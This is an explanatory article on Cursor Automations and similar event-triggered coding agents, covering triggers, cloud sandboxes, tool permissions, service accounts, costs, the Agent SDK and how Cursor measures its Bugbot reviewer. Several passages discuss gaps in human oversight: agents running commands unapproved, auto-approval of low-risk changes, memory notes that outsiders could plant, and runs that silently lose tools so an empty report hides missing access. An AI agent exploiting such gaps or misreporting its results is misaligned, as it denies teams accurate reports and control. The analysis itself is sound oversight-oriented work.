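# Cursor Automations and coding agents that start without a prompt

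## What Cursor released in March 2026 and why

On 5 March 2026, Cursor released Cursor Automations, a feature of its AI code editor that starts a coding agent without a person typing a request. A coding agent is an AI model that reads and edits code, runs commands and checks the results over many steps. An automation is a saved set of triggers, instructions, tools and permissions. A trigger is the event or time that starts the agent, such as a new message in a chat channel or nine o'clock each morning. Each execution, from trigger to result, is called a run.

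SpaceX acquired Cursor, whose legal name is Anysphere, on 14 August 2026 for $60 billion in SpaceX stock. Fortune (2026) reported the agreement in June. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) took the closing date from a regulatory filing, and The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* credits two Bloomberg reporters with the news. Cursor has confirmed the sale on its site.

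### One code change, from proposal to release

Suppose an online shop shows "1 items" when a customer puts one item in the basket. The shop keeps its code in a repository, which stores the project's files and a history of every change to them. Many teams host their repositories on GitHub. A customer complains, and a support worker files an issue, a short report of the fault, in a tracking program such as Linear or Jira. A developer picks up the issue, creates a branch (a separate working copy of the code) and corrects the two lines that build the phrase.

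Customers still see the old wording. The developer next opens a pull request (PR), which proposes the change to the team and shows the diff, a comparison of the old and new lines. Opening the PR starts continuous integration (CI), the automatic tests and checks that run on each proposed change. One test might put zero, one and two items in a basket and compare the results with the expected wording. If it fails, the developer fixes the code and pushes (uploads) a new version, and the checks run again.

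A colleague meanwhile reads the diff for problems the tests miss, such as the same faulty phrase on the invoice or a correction that spoils the French version of the site. Once the reviewer approves and the checks pass, someone merges the pull request into the main branch, from which the team builds its product. The team, or a script acting for it, then deploys the new build to the servers that customers use. From then on, a monitoring service such as Datadog records errors and load, and if either becomes abnormal, an alerting service such as PagerDuty pages the engineer on call.

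The correction was two lines long. People spent most of their time on the steps around it, and Cursor built Automations for those steps.

### The launch and its stated reason

According to Cursor's changelog entry for the release, *Automations*, a run can start on a schedule or in response to an event in Slack (a workplace chat program), Linear, GitHub or PagerDuty. Teams can connect other systems, such as a payment system or a home-made dashboard, through webhooks, which are web addresses that another program calls to report an event. The agent then works on a remote machine, using the AI model and outside tools the team has chosen.

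Pertschuk, Kaplan and Ma give Cursor's reason in the launch post, *Build agents that run automatically*. They write that coding agents let every engineer produce much more code, but that code review, monitoring and maintenance have not sped up to the same extent. In the shop's case, an agent could write the two-line correction in about a minute, but the colleague would need just as long as before to read it. If ten such corrections arrived in a day, they would have to wait for the colleague to review them.

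The argument is plausible, but Pertschuk and colleagues give no figures for it. They draw on several weeks of running automations on Cursor's own code and sort what they built into "review and monitoring" and "chores". Some of these automations reduce reviewers' work. One audits code for security flaws after each push to the main branch, and another assigns reviewers to risky changes. Others write new code. One responds to incidents and opens a pull request with a proposed fix, and another looks for untested code every morning and also opens a pull request. A person or another automation then has to check those pull requests. Automations therefore speeds up the slow stages but also sends them more work, and whether a team benefits overall depends on whether it mostly runs automations that reduce reviewers' work or ones that write new code.

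Cursor already had a working precedent in Bugbot, its pull request reviewer, which Pertschuk and colleagues call "in many ways the original automation". At launch, the company estimated that the system ran hundreds of automations an hour, according to TechBriefly (2026). Even two hundred an hour would make 4,800 a day. The estimate counts how often agents start and doesn't measure how many runs produced something a team kept.

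Jonas Nelle, Cursor's engineering chief for asynchronous agents (agents that work while the developer does something else), told TechCrunch, "It's not that humans are completely out of the picture." He said people do not always start the work, but are "called in at the right points in this conveyor belt." *Cursor launches 'Automations' to let AI coding agents run tasks independently*, a Hans India article that reprinted his comments, adds that developers get an alert only when a run needs their input or approval.

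Nelle's conveyor belt image doesn't specify who picks the right points for people to step in. In Cursor's own examples, the person who sets up the automation picks them in advance. In one example, after an incident, on-call engineers receive a message and a proposed fix, which they can accept or reject. In another, an agent rates pull requests by risk and approves the low-risk ones without a reviewer. A developer watching an agent can step in at any time, including when something unforeseen happens, but in an automation a mistake made between two of the chosen points carries through to the next one, if there is one.

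### From autocomplete to agents that nobody prompts

Digital Watch's *Cursor launches tool to automate agentic coding workflows* describes the launch as a break with the "prompt-and-monitor" model, in which a developer types a request, follows the agent's progress, corrects its mistakes and then types the next request. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* makes the same distinction for GitHub's own product: a user hands over a task each time in a manually started session, but defines it only once in an automation. Prompting has the advantage that the person who asked knows what the result should look like and is there when it arrives. But it takes attention, and the work begins only when someone remembers to ask, which few people do every morning for a routine question such as which of yesterday's changes lack tests.

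Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder and chief executive, had set out the thinking behind the release in February 2026. Truell, in *The third era of AI software development*, divides AI-assisted programming into three eras:

- **Autocomplete.** The editor suggests the next few words or lines, and the programmer accepts them with the Tab key. Truell gives this era nearly two years.
- **Synchronous agents.** The developer directs an agent through prompts and responses and stays involved at every step. Truell suspects that this era may not last even one year.
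- **Cloud agents.** A coding agent works for hours on a remote virtual machine and comes back with logs, video recordings and a live preview, which a person can judge faster than a long diff.

Truell explains the move from the second era to the third by the limits of synchronous agents. They need a person's attention in real time and compete for the resources of the developer's computer, so one developer can handle only a few at once. Running agents on remote machines removes both limits. The evidence for the earlier move, from autocomplete to agents, comes from user counts. In March 2025, Cursor had about five Tab users for every two agent users. By the time Truell wrote, it had two agent users for every Tab user, and agent use had grown more than fifteenfold in a year. Truell also reports that cloud agents created 35% of the pull requests that Cursor merged internally.

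These numbers describe Cursor's customers and staff, who are not typical programmers, and Truell's three eras match the order in which the company released its products. The scheme is too neat as a history of the whole field and more useful as a statement of what Cursor was trying to build. In the third era, the developer still provides the "initial direction" and hands off each task manually. Automations, which followed within weeks, removed that step for recurring work.

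Truell points out that a single developer can work around a broken environment or a flaky test (one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code), but when agents work at industrial scale, the same fault interrupts every run. This problem matters more when nobody is present at the start of a run.

Cursor has continued to use this scheme of eras. In *Introducing Projects*, Robbins and Lindh present a product introduced on 10 September 2026 as a concrete example of the third era. The product is a coordinating agent that keeps track of a piece of work over months, delegates parts of it to as many as thousands of other agents, and carries out recurring tasks without being prompted.

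### Was Cursor first?

Cursor was not the first to offer software that starts by itself, and Pertschuk and colleagues do not say it was. Such programs are far older than language models. Cron, the Unix scheduler, dates from the 1970s, and system administrators still use it to run scripts at night. The timeline in GitHub Next's *GitHub Agentic Workflows* begins in 2018 with GitHub Actions, which runs a team's scripts at set times or when something happens in a repository. Bots such as Dependabot have long opened pull requests on their own to update outdated software libraries.

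Scripts and bots of this sort follow steps that a programmer has written out. A nightly script can report that a test failed, but it cannot find out why unless its author foresaw the cause. A coding agent receives a goal in ordinary language and works out the steps during the run. The new element in 2026 was pairing an old kind of trigger with a coding agent, and individual developers had done even that before the vendors. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) acknowledges that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had been automating it with cron jobs and servers they maintained themselves.

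Among the large vendors, OpenAI released a feature called Automations a month before Cursor did. It was part of the desktop app for OpenAI's agent Codex, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing the Codex app*, dates to 2 February. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) describes Automations as instructions that run on a schedule and deliver their results to a review queue. OpenAI's staff used them to sort new issues every day and to summarize CI failures. Events could not trigger them, and they ran only while the user's computer was open. OpenAI said that it was still building triggers in the cloud.

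Cursor was also not the first to let repository events start an agent. On 13 February, twenty days before Cursor's launch, GitHub (2026) opened a technical preview of Agentic Workflows, which came closer to what Cursor would offer. A team describes a task in a plain text file, and GitHub Actions starts a coding agent on a schedule, on a command in a comment, or when someone files an issue or opens a pull request. By default, the agent can only read, and it writes through a short list of actions the team approved beforehand.

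Among the products compared here, Cursor was the first to offer ready-made triggers from outside the repository, so a Slack message or a PagerDuty incident could start a run without any programming by the customer. Cursor was not the first to let agents start without a prompt, and a smaller vendor may have offered these triggers sooner.

Other large vendors followed. Anthropic released routines for Claude Code in April and has since renamed them scheduled tasks, although they don't need a schedule. In June, GitHub announced automations for Copilot, its AI assistant, in *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026). In August, GitHub (2026) added comments as a trigger, so a user can write an agreed phrase under an issue and an agent will start examining the error logs. This is close to an ordinary prompt, except that someone wrote the actual instructions earlier. Carrow (2026)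 tried a preview in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, in *VS Code Agents Can Now Work While You're Away*. Railway, which hosts other companies' applications, announced a similar feature in *Changelog #0318* (2026).

| Product | Released | What can start a run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex app, Automations | 2 February 2026 | Schedule | OpenAI |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | 13 February 2026 (technical preview) | Schedule; issue and pull request events; command in a comment; manual start | GitHub |
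| Cursor Automations | 5 March 2026 | Schedule; events in Slack, Linear, GitHub and PagerDuty; webhooks | Cursor |
| Claude Code routines | 14 April 2026 (research preview) | Schedule; call from another program; GitHub events | Anthropic |
| GitHub Copilot automations | 2 June 2026 | Schedule; new issue; new or updated pull request; comments from 3 August | GitHub |
| VS Code automations | In preview by 3 October 2026 | Schedule, for runs on the user's own computer | Carrow |
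| Railway automations | November 2026 | Schedule; alert from a monitor; the user's own pull requests | Railway |

Agents with similar triggers can differ greatly in how much they do alone. A scheduled automation in VS Code can run in the cloud or on the developer's computer, which must then be awake. Microsoft's *Create and manage agent automations* lists issue and pull request events as additional triggers for the cloud version. Carrow found that the local version defaults to manual permissions, so the session starts on time but waits for the developer to return if it needs approval to read a file or run a command. Railway at first gave every run full access to the customer's project. On 26 November it reported a new default that requires a person to approve any change a run proposes.

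## How an automation runs, from trigger to result

At the online shop with the "1 items" fault, support workers report problems in a public Slack channel. The developers have created an automation that starts a coding agent whenever someone posts there. The agent's saved instructions are to look for the cause in the code, fix it if the fix is small, and otherwise describe what it found. At seven in the morning, a support worker posts the complaint about the basket.

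Slack notifies Cursor of the message. Cursor's servers match it to the automation's trigger, start a virtual machine and copy the shop's repository onto it. The agent reads its instructions, the message and any notes from earlier runs. It then searches the code, corrects the two lines and runs the tests. If they pass, it opens a pull request and posts a link in Slack. If the message were a question about the holiday rota, the best result would be no action. No developer is at work yet, so what the agent can access and do depends on settings that somebody saved, or left at their defaults, weeks earlier.

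### What can start a run

Cursor has added triggers for GitLab, Bitbucket Cloud and Sentry since launch, according to the November 2026 version of its Automations reference page. GitLab and Bitbucket Cloud host repositories, as GitHub does, and Sentry collects errors from running software.

| Source of the trigger | On the launch list? | What can start a run in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Yes | A preset interval or a custom timetable |
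| GitHub | Yes | A new, updated or merged pull request; a push to a branch; a comment, review or label change; a finished CI check or workflow |
| GitLab | No | A new, updated or merged pull request; a push to a branch; a comment, approval or label change |
| Bitbucket Cloud | No | A new, updated or merged pull request; a push to a branch; a comment or approval |
| Slack | Yes | A new message; an emoji reaction; a new public channel |
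| Linear | Yes | A new issue; a change of status; the end of a work cycle |
| Sentry | No | A new or changed error report |
| PagerDuty | Yes | A new, acknowledged or resolved incident |
| Webhook | Yes | A call from any program that has the address and key |

Cursor added the triggers in stages. Tech Dev Notes' *Protected Git Scopes* (2026), an entry in an independent log of changes to Cursor's documentation, dates five of the GitHub events and the emoji reaction to 18 June. Tech Dev Notes' *pages/cloud-agent/automations.txt*, a copy of the reference page from 26 June, lists GitLab and Sentry but not yet Bitbucket. With the emoji reaction, as with the comment trigger in GitHub's Copilot automations, a person decides whether a message should start a run.

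An automation can have several triggers, and any one of them starts the agent. If the shop's developers add "new Linear issue" to "new Slack message", either event starts it, and they cannot require both. In the launch thread on Cursor's forum, users asked for "and" and "or" conditions, but the November reference still describes only the original behavior, in which any trigger is enough. A team that needs a combined condition has to write it into the instructions. The agent then starts on either event and stops if the condition isn't met, but the team still pays for that short run.

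Event triggers also fire only when something happens. One user in the launch thread wanted a Slack message whenever a pull request had gone 24 hours without a review. No event occurs at the 24-hour mark, so the suggested solution was a daily run that looks for neglected pull requests. That run can find a pull request almost a day after it passes the mark. Scheduled runs may also start late, but never early.

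Teams can filter some triggers. They can limit a Linear trigger to issues that move into a chosen status, or a label trigger to one label. Without a filter, a Slack message trigger reacts only to top-level posts in a channel. With a keyword or regular expression (a pattern that text must match) as a filter, it also reacts to matching replies in threads. If the shop's developers filter for "basket", the post about the holiday rota won't start a run, but five colleagues who discuss the basket fault in a thread could start five more runs. The channel has to be public with or without a filter. Most pull request triggers don't fire for pull requests from forks, which are copies of a repository under another account.

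Webhooks handle all other events. When someone saves an automation with a webhook trigger, Cursor provides a private web address, and the creator generates a key for it. A call to that address includes the key and a body in JSON, a common text format for labelled data. If the body has a text field named `context`, the agent receives that text along with its instructions, and the other fields as additional data. The shop's payment system could send "Refund 8812 failed twice" as the context and add the amount, the time and the error code.

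In the launch thread, one user could not work out how to make an automation use the data in a call. Another found that some tools send so much data that the agent loses track of the task, and used a separate program to trim it first. The `context` field gives the caller a place for the important part, but a team whose monitoring tool sends a lot of data may still want to trim it.

If an agent starts, the reply to the call contains the agent's ID. Otherwise, the reply contains an error, such as code 401 for a missing or unknown key. The payment system has to check again later for the result of the work. That result may not be final, because the automation can resume work with the same agent and Cursor does not mark which stretch of work is the last. The company suggests checking for ten more minutes after the latest stretch ends, but warns that another could still follow.

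### On the cloud machine

According to Cursor's *Security overview*, each agent gets its own virtual machine, which runs on Firecracker, a technology for small virtual machines. One agent cannot see another's code or files. The machine holds the repository, the software libraries the project needs, and any passwords and keys the team has stored for it. It has internet access unless someone restricts it. Cursor keeps encrypted copies of the disk for 90 days after their last use, so a later run can start without copying the whole repository again.

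The creator of an automation can give it no repository, one or several. GitHub triggers require at least one, but automations that start from Slack or on a schedule have none by default. If the shop's developers had left that default in place, the agent could have read the complaint about the basket and replied, but it could not have worked on the code. A run without a repository suits work such as summarizing messages. At launch, automations could use only one repository, which annoyed users who wanted a single weekly summary of changes across all of theirs.

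The agent starts with the saved instructions and the details of the event. It can also read its memories, notes written during this or earlier runs of the same automation. In the shop's case, one note might be that complaints about delivery dates usually come from the carrier's system and need no change to the code. Cursor stores the notes outside the machine, so they remain after Cursor deletes it. People can read, edit and delete them in the automation's settings, and the agent can delete notes it considers outdated. A wrong note also carries over to later runs, whether the agent made a mistake or an outsider planted the note.

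During the run, the agent executes terminal commands without asking for approval. Cursor says an agent cannot work through a series of failing tests if it must stop for permission at every step. But nobody can refuse a bad command before it runs, so the limits of the machine, the network settings and the permissions of the connected accounts have to contain the damage.

How well the agent can check its work depends on how completely the team has set up the machine. Cursor's *Cloud Agents* compares an agent without a working development environment to an engineer without a computer. If the shop's tests need a database and the machine has none, the agent can still write a correction but cannot check whether it works.

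With a complete environment, the agent can run tests and also use a full desktop with a browser, which it operates by mouse and keyboard, according to Cursor's *Capabilities*. It could start the shop's website on the virtual machine, put one item in the basket, see "1 item" and attach a screenshot or a recording to the pull request. Automations lacked this ability at launch. One early user wrote that the omission made the product hardly worth using, since they would not merge a fix without seeing the bug reproduced and then gone.

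A recording makes the reviewer's job easier, but the agent chooses what to record. Pertschuk and colleagues write that the agent "verifies its own output". If the agent doesn't think of the invoice, it will not check it, and the recording would show a correct basket while customers could still receive bills for "1 items".

The agent works on a separate branch and submits its changes as a draft pull request. Cursor promises in its security overview that nothing merges until a person has reviewed the change. That is the usual path for a cloud agent's work, but the promise holds only if the team's rules require human review. Cursor also sells an agent that approves low-risk changes.

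After opening a pull request, a cloud agent on a team plan tries to fix CI failures in it if the checks run on GitHub Actions. The agent stops after ten attempts, and it does not try if a person has since pushed a commit to the branch or if the same check already fails on the code the branch started from.

### Tools and their defaults

By default, every automation can open pull requests (if it has a repository), keep memories and operate the desktop. Pull request creation has been a default only since June, according to Tech Dev Notes. A new automation can therefore propose code changes even if its creator never considered whether it should.

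The creator has to add the other tools. One lets the agent comment on a pull request, either as a whole or on single lines. To approve pull requests, the agent needs a separate setting turned on, which also lets it request changes and dismiss earlier reviews. Another tool lets the agent assign reviewers, whom it can choose by searching the repository's history for people who know that part of the code. By default, then, an agent can propose changes but not approve them. This is a sensible limit, but turning on the approval setting removes it for every later run.

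For Slack, Cursor offers one tool for reading public channels and one for sending messages. The creator can restrict messages to a single channel or let the agent choose. Letting the agent choose also gives it read access to the public channels it can post in.

MCP servers connect the agent to other services. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for a program to offer tools and data to an AI model. Connecting a server gives the agent every tool that server offers. If the shop's developers connect an issue tracker so that the agent can look for duplicate reports, the agent can also close issues if the server has a tool for that. The instructions may forbid closing issues, but that is less reliable than not giving the agent the tool.

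How a server connects also affects how safe its credentials are. Cursor recommends servers that the agent reaches over the web, because Cursor's systems pass the requests along and the agent never holds the password or key. If a server runs inside the virtual machine instead, the agent can read the server's settings, including any keys in them.

If a server rejects an automation's credentials, for example because they have expired or someone has revoked them, the run continues without that server's tools. The run's page shows an "MCP authentication failed" event, but Cursor sends no notification, according to its help page. Enterprise customers can export the event to their own monitoring and set an alert there.

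Continuing without a tool is reasonable when the tool is minor, but losing an essential one can go unnoticed. Suppose an automation reads the shop's error logs through an MCP server every night and posts to Slack only if it finds something unusual. If its login expires, it can't read the logs. Unless the instructions tell the agent to report missing access, it may post nothing, and the developers would likely assume that it found nothing unusual. They would notice the problem only if they opened the run's page or questioned why there had been no posts for weeks.

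Good instructions reduce this risk. Cursor advises creators to write down what the agent should do in different cases and to set a standard for when it should open a pull request, comment or do nothing. A creator could also require every run to end with a one-line message listing the sources the agent managed to read. The team would have to give these messages a little attention each day, but without them it couldn't tell whether the agent had found nothing or had been unable to read its sources.

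### Identity and access

A team has to decide whose identity an automation uses. If it runs as "Me", it has the creator's access rights, the creator pays for it, and its pull requests appear under the creator's GitHub account. Reviewers then see a colleague's name on a change the colleague may never have read. Cursor signs every commit (saved change) a cloud agent makes, which helps reviewers tell the agent's work from the colleague's own.

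The alternative is a service account, an identity that belongs to the team rather than to a person. The team pays, pull requests appear under the name `cursor`, and the automation keeps working when its creator leaves the company. Only a team administrator can choose this setting. Comments and approvals on GitHub come from `cursor` under either setting, and Slack messages come from the Cursor bot.

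Until September 2026, all the automations a team owned shared one service account, according to an earlier version of Cursor's reference page. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* dates the change in the documentation to 23 September. Each automation that runs as a service account now has its own, which Cursor creates the first time someone saves the automation with that setting. Some older automations remain on the shared account until someone saves them again. Cursor's help page still calls the service account "the team's shared account".

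Cursor's *Service Accounts* says that separate accounts let administrators trace a run to the system that started it, cap what an account may spend in a billing period, and suspend or archive one account. If each automation has its own account, an administrator can stop a faulty one without stopping the rest. If ten automations share an account and one begins to open dozens of useless pull requests, the account's name does not reveal which one is at fault, and archiving the account stops all ten. If the shared account has a spending cap, the faulty automation can also use up the allowance of the other nine.

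These controls come with the Enterprise plan, and new service accounts have no spending cap until an administrator sets one. An account that reaches its cap stops working for the rest of the billing period unless an administrator raises it. If an automation responds to incidents, stopping it could do more harm than the extra spending.

Separate accounts do less to limit which code an automation can reach. A service account can start agents on any repository that the team has opened to Cursor's GitHub app, while an ordinary cloud agent can reach only the repositories available to the person who started it. Switching an automation from "Me" to a service account can therefore widen its access, and the team has to narrow it again through the automation's choice of repositories and the GitHub app's permissions. Separate accounts limit access to outside services more clearly. Each login to an MCP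 server belongs to a single identity, even when a team shares the server, so each account can hold only the logins its automation needs.

Who may edit an automation matters as much as the account it uses. Under the September rules, only administrators could manage an automation that ran as the team's service account. The newer settings can let all members edit one. This is convenient for a small team, but any member can then rewrite the instructions of an agent whose powers an administrator approved. On the Enterprise plan, the audit log records when someone creates, edits, switches on or off, or deletes a shared automation, but it doesn't cover private ones, which run in their creator's name.

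### What a run every two hours costs

Cursor bills automations as cloud agents, which means it charges by the token, a small piece of text that AI models read and write. In the forum thread *What is the pricing structure for using Cloud Agents?*, FirefoxMetzger asked whether running dozens of virtual machines would add to the bill. A Cursor employee replied that the company doesn't charge separately for the machine, its processor or its memory. The cost of an automation therefore depends on how often it runs, which model it uses and how much the model reads and writes.

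Pertschuk and colleagues describe an automation that runs on a schedule. Abhishek Singh, who works at the software company Rippling, posts meeting notes and to-do items in a Slack channel during the day. Every two hours, an agent reads them along with his pull requests, Jira issues and Slack mentions, removes duplicates and posts an overview.

Cursor publishes average costs per task for CursorBench, its own benchmark for comparing models. It calculates them by multiplying the tokens a model used on each task by the published prices. The table shows what 360 runs would cost at the November 2026 averages for three Anthropic models, each at high effort.

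| Model | CursorBench 4.1 score | Average cost per task | Cost of 360 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 37.5% | $0.31 | $112 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 43.8% | $1.41 | $508 |
| Fable 5.2 | 56.5% | $10.51 | $3,784 |

Fable 5.2 costs 34 times as much as Haiku 5.5 and scores 19 points higher, but the extra ability may be worth nothing for sorting notes and removing duplicates. The most expensive model doesn't have the highest score either, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon reached 63.7% at $6.54 a task. If Singh's agent ran only on weekdays, every two hours from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., it would run 132 times in a month with 22 working days. The monthly cost would fall to about $41 with Haiku, $186 with Sonnet and $1,387 with Fable.

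Benchmark averages only approximate what a real run costs. An agent that finds three new notes and no duplicates may cost far less than the average, while one that has to search a large repository for the cause of a crash may cost far more. FirefoxMetzger paid 21 cents for a first cloud agent run with one of Anthropic's Opus models. The current Opus 5.5 averages $2.85 a task on CursorBench at medium effort. The 21-cent figure comes from a single test run under an older price list, so it gives only a rough idea of how large the gap can be.

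Long inputs can change how the models rank by cost. Automations always use the largest context window a model supports, so a single request can be very long. According to Cursor's *Models & Pricing*, Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for any request with more than 100,000 input tokens. If all of an automation's requests exceeded that threshold, the $112 in the table could rise to as much as $558, which is more than the Sonnet figure. Sonnet's price does not increase with length. A team that chose Haiku to save money would benefit from checking the size of its requests after the first few days.

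Automations also require a subscription. The cheapest current individual plan that includes them is Premium, at $30 a month. Its included usage covers only Cursor's own models, so customers pay for every Claude request from prepaid credit. An automation that uses one of Cursor's models draws on a weekly allowance first and may cost nothing extra. On team plans, Cursor adds 25 cents per million tokens for many outside models, including Sonnet 5.5. Haiku 5.5 is exempt because of its low price for repeated input.

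A schedule fixes the number of runs in advance. With an event trigger, the number depends on how often people post, push or comment, so a busy week costs more than a quiet one. Customers can set a monthly limit on paid usage to avoid a surprising bill, but the automation may then stop before the month ends.

### From a form to a folder of code

Most people will probably create an automation by filling in a form. They enter a trigger, instructions, tools and repositories, then activate the automation. Cursor offers templates with many of these fields already filled in, and the creator can start a test run while editing. Since June, developers have also been able to type `/automate` in an agent session and describe the task in plain language, and Cursor fills in the triggers, instructions and tools. This is faster, but the developer should still read the list of tools, because a request like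 "tell me about new bugs" does not specify whether the agent may also open pull requests. Projects, Cursor's coordinating agents for long pieces of work, can also set up automations.

Larger teams may prefer to define automations with Terraform, a program that creates and changes online services according to text files. Each automation is an entry in one of these files, which also sets who may edit the automation and whether it runs as its owner or as a service account. In the form, someone can give an agent the power to approve pull requests with a click, and others may never notice. If the team keeps its Terraform files in a repository, the same change appears in a diff, and a colleague can object before it takes effect.

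On 20 October 2026, Cursor released a software kit for teams that want to program their own agent. Cursor's *Agent SDK* (2026) describes an agent as a folder of files. One file holds the instructions, and each file in the tools subfolder defines one action the model can call. Other subfolders hold procedures for particular tasks, connections to MCP servers, and the channels through which the agent receives events and messages, such as pull request and CI events, Slack mentions, webhooks and schedules. A team can write a tool that only assigns a reviewer, so it has finer control than it would with an MCP server that comes with all its tools at once. The team can run the finished agent on Cursor's servers or its own.

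The kit also includes tests, which Cursor calls evals. An eval sends the agent a fixed message and checks which tools it used, the inputs it gave them and the format of its reply. The shop's developers could send the complaint about the basket and require that the agent open one pull request in the right repository and send nothing to customers. If they run this test in CI, it can catch a careless edit to the instructions before the new version goes into use. A replay command sends the agent the events from a real past pull request, so the developers can see how it would have handled them.

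These tests are good at catching an agent that uses the wrong tool or skips a required step. They are worse at catching poor judgment, because an agent can call the right tool with a well-formed but mistaken diagnosis. Fixed messages also cover only the situations someone thought to include. A model may respond differently to the same message the next time, so one passed test is limited evidence about later runs. The kit records every message and tool call, so a developer can at least reconstruct what went wrong.

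A team at Cursor used the kit to build an agent that compares every pull request in the company's main codebase with a collection of lessons from past work. Lalkaka reports in *Introducing the Agent SDK* that building it took about a day. When a change contradicts a lesson, the agent flags the conflict and cites the lesson, and the engineers resolve it. Lalkaka does not report how often the engineers found the agent's objections justified. Cursor uses the same framework for its own commercial agents, including Bugbot.

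## Bugbot and the review of every pull request

Bugbot is several months older than Automations. Cursor first built it to reduce its own engineers' review work, according to Kaplan's *Building a better Bugbot*. Bugbot left beta in July 2025, and by January 2026 it was reviewing more than two million pull requests a month.

At the online shop, the developer who corrected "1 items" opens a pull request, which starts Bugbot. It reads the diff and any comments people have left, then posts comments beside the relevant lines. If the new code counts the items before checking that the customer has a basket, Bugbot might explain that the page will crash for a first-time visitor and suggest moving the check up. Each later push starts another review, and anyone can request an extra one by typing `bugbot run` in a comment. Bugbot skips draft pull requests unless someone changes the default.

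According to Cursor's reference page, *Bugbot*, the tool comments on pull requests but doesn't block merges by default, and its GitHub check shows "neutral" when it finds something. Organizations with access to a stricter setting can make the check fail if findings are unresolved. Otherwise the pull request's author decides what to do about each comment, and a colleague who reviews the change can see which comments the author ignored. The agent that approves low-risk changes can also use Bugbot's findings.

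An author who knows the code can spot a false alarm by reading the comment. A missed bug is harder to notice, because the check shows "success" both when the code is sound and when Bugbot has overlooked something. A colleague, a test or a customer then has to find the bug.

### From eight passes to one agent

At launch, Bugbot ran a fixed sequence of steps. A model read the diff eight times, with the changes in a different order each time, because the order affected its line of reasoning. The system then grouped similar reports and discarded any bug that only one pass had found. It merged each remaining group into a single description and removed unwanted categories such as compiler warnings. A second model looked for false positives, and the last step removed bugs that Bugbot had already posted.

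If five of the eight passes report the missing basket check, the order of the files probably didn't cause the report. But the vote also discards any subtle bug found in only one pass, along with the bad guesses.

In autumn 2025, Cursor replaced the sequence with an agent that reads the diff, calls tools and chooses where to look further. For the basket change, it could open the code that calls the new function and check whether a visitor without a basket can reach that function. Kaplan writes that this redesign brought the largest gains of any change Cursor tried.

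Cursor also reversed the prompts. It had needed to restrain the earlier models to keep false positives down, but the agent was too cautious, so the new prompts told it to investigate every suspicious pattern and to report a possible problem when in doubt. Kaplan doesn't explain why the agent behaved so differently. One likely reason is that a model given only a fixed piece of text has to guess about the rest of the program, so it makes sense to discourage guessing. An agent can investigate a suspicion and drop it if the code is fine, so a prompt that discourages suspicion also prevents useful investigation.

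Cursor gave the agent less material at the start and let it fetch more as needed. Small changes to the tools had large effects. Many experiments made Bugbot worse, which the team could tell only because it had already found a way to measure results.

### The share of bugs that authors fix

Cursor measures Bugbot by its resolution rate, the share of reported bugs that the author has fixed by the time the pull request merges. A language model compares each report with the final code to determine whether the bug was fixed. While developing the measure, Cursor checked examples with the pull request authors and found nearly all the model's classifications correct. According to a reply in the forum thread *Bugbot 'issues resolved'*, closing a comment thread on GitHub doesn't affect the count, and the model sometimes fails to recognize a real fix.

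The values below all come from Cursor. The first two are from Kaplan, and the third is from Kaplan's *Closing the code review loop with Bugbot Autofix*. The April value is from Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, the May values are from Cursor's *Bugbot Effort Levels*, and the June value is from Cursor's *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper*.

| Date | Resolution rate | Bugs reported per run |
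|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 52% | 0.4 |
| January 2026 | Over 70% | 0.7 |
| February 2026 | 76% | Not given |
| April 2026 | 78.13% (public repositories only) | Not given |
| May 2026 | Over 79% | 0.7 at default effort, 0.95 at high effort |
| June 2026 | Not given | 0.62 |

The rate has risen with every announcement, though more slowly each time. In June, Cursor presented 0.62 bugs per run as an improvement on 0.56, although it had reported 0.7 a month earlier, and it did not explain the difference. The June version runs on Composer 2.5, a model Cursor trained itself, and takes about 90 seconds per review, down from about five minutes.

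If the May rate and the June count both held, Bugbot would report about 62 bugs in 100 reviews. Authors would fix about 49 of them, and the other 13 reports would be unresolved when the code merged.

Zhao calls the unresolved reports false positives. Some surely are, but a pull request's author may also agree with a report and postpone the repair, or merge in a hurry. Resolved reports can be false positives too. Suppose Bugbot warns that a discount could be negative. The author knows that the shop's pricing service never returns a negative discount, but adds a check anyway because that is quicker than disputing the report. Because the code now handles the case, the model counts a resolved bug even though there never was one.

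A fix can also be incomplete. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, built artificial histories of small Python programs with 441 review concerns, some fixed, some partly fixed and some reintroduced later. One crude method, which treated a concern as settled once the lines under the comment had changed, wrongly cleared 72.9% of the cases in which the fault remained. Bugbot's measure should do better, since a model reads the final code and checks whether the problem is gone. But when Alenezi ran a test based only on the reviewer's own example, every partial fix passed. A model relying on a single example in Bugbot's comment could make the same mistake. A check at merge time also can't catch a later change that brings the bug back.

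The score's largest gap is that it leaves out the bugs Bugbot never reports. A tool that flagged only one obvious error in a thousand pull requests could score 100%. Cursor guards against this by also tracking bugs reported per run, but that doesn't show how many bugs the code contained. Cursor also has a benchmark, BugBench, made of real changes in which people have marked the bugs. It could supply an estimate, but Kaplan publishes no scores from it.

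Some indirect evidence suggests that a single review misses bugs. Smale, Volkov and Zhao (2026), in *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper*, acknowledge that when Bugbot reviewed a whole pull request again after each push, it could flag code it had already passed. If those later flags were right, the first review had missed something. Cursor responded by letting teams limit each review to changes since the last one, and this is now the default. With this setting, pull request authors get fewer unexpected flags on older code, but Bugbot also doesn't check that code a second time.

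*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 pull requests with 447 improvements that human reviewers had suggested on them. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the reviewers' points. About 40% of the many other points it raised were meaningful. The study didn't test Bugbot, and the human comments covered code quality in general, so the result doesn't show how much Bugbot misses. Still, the small overlap is a good reason to keep the human reviewer even when the tool's comments are useful.

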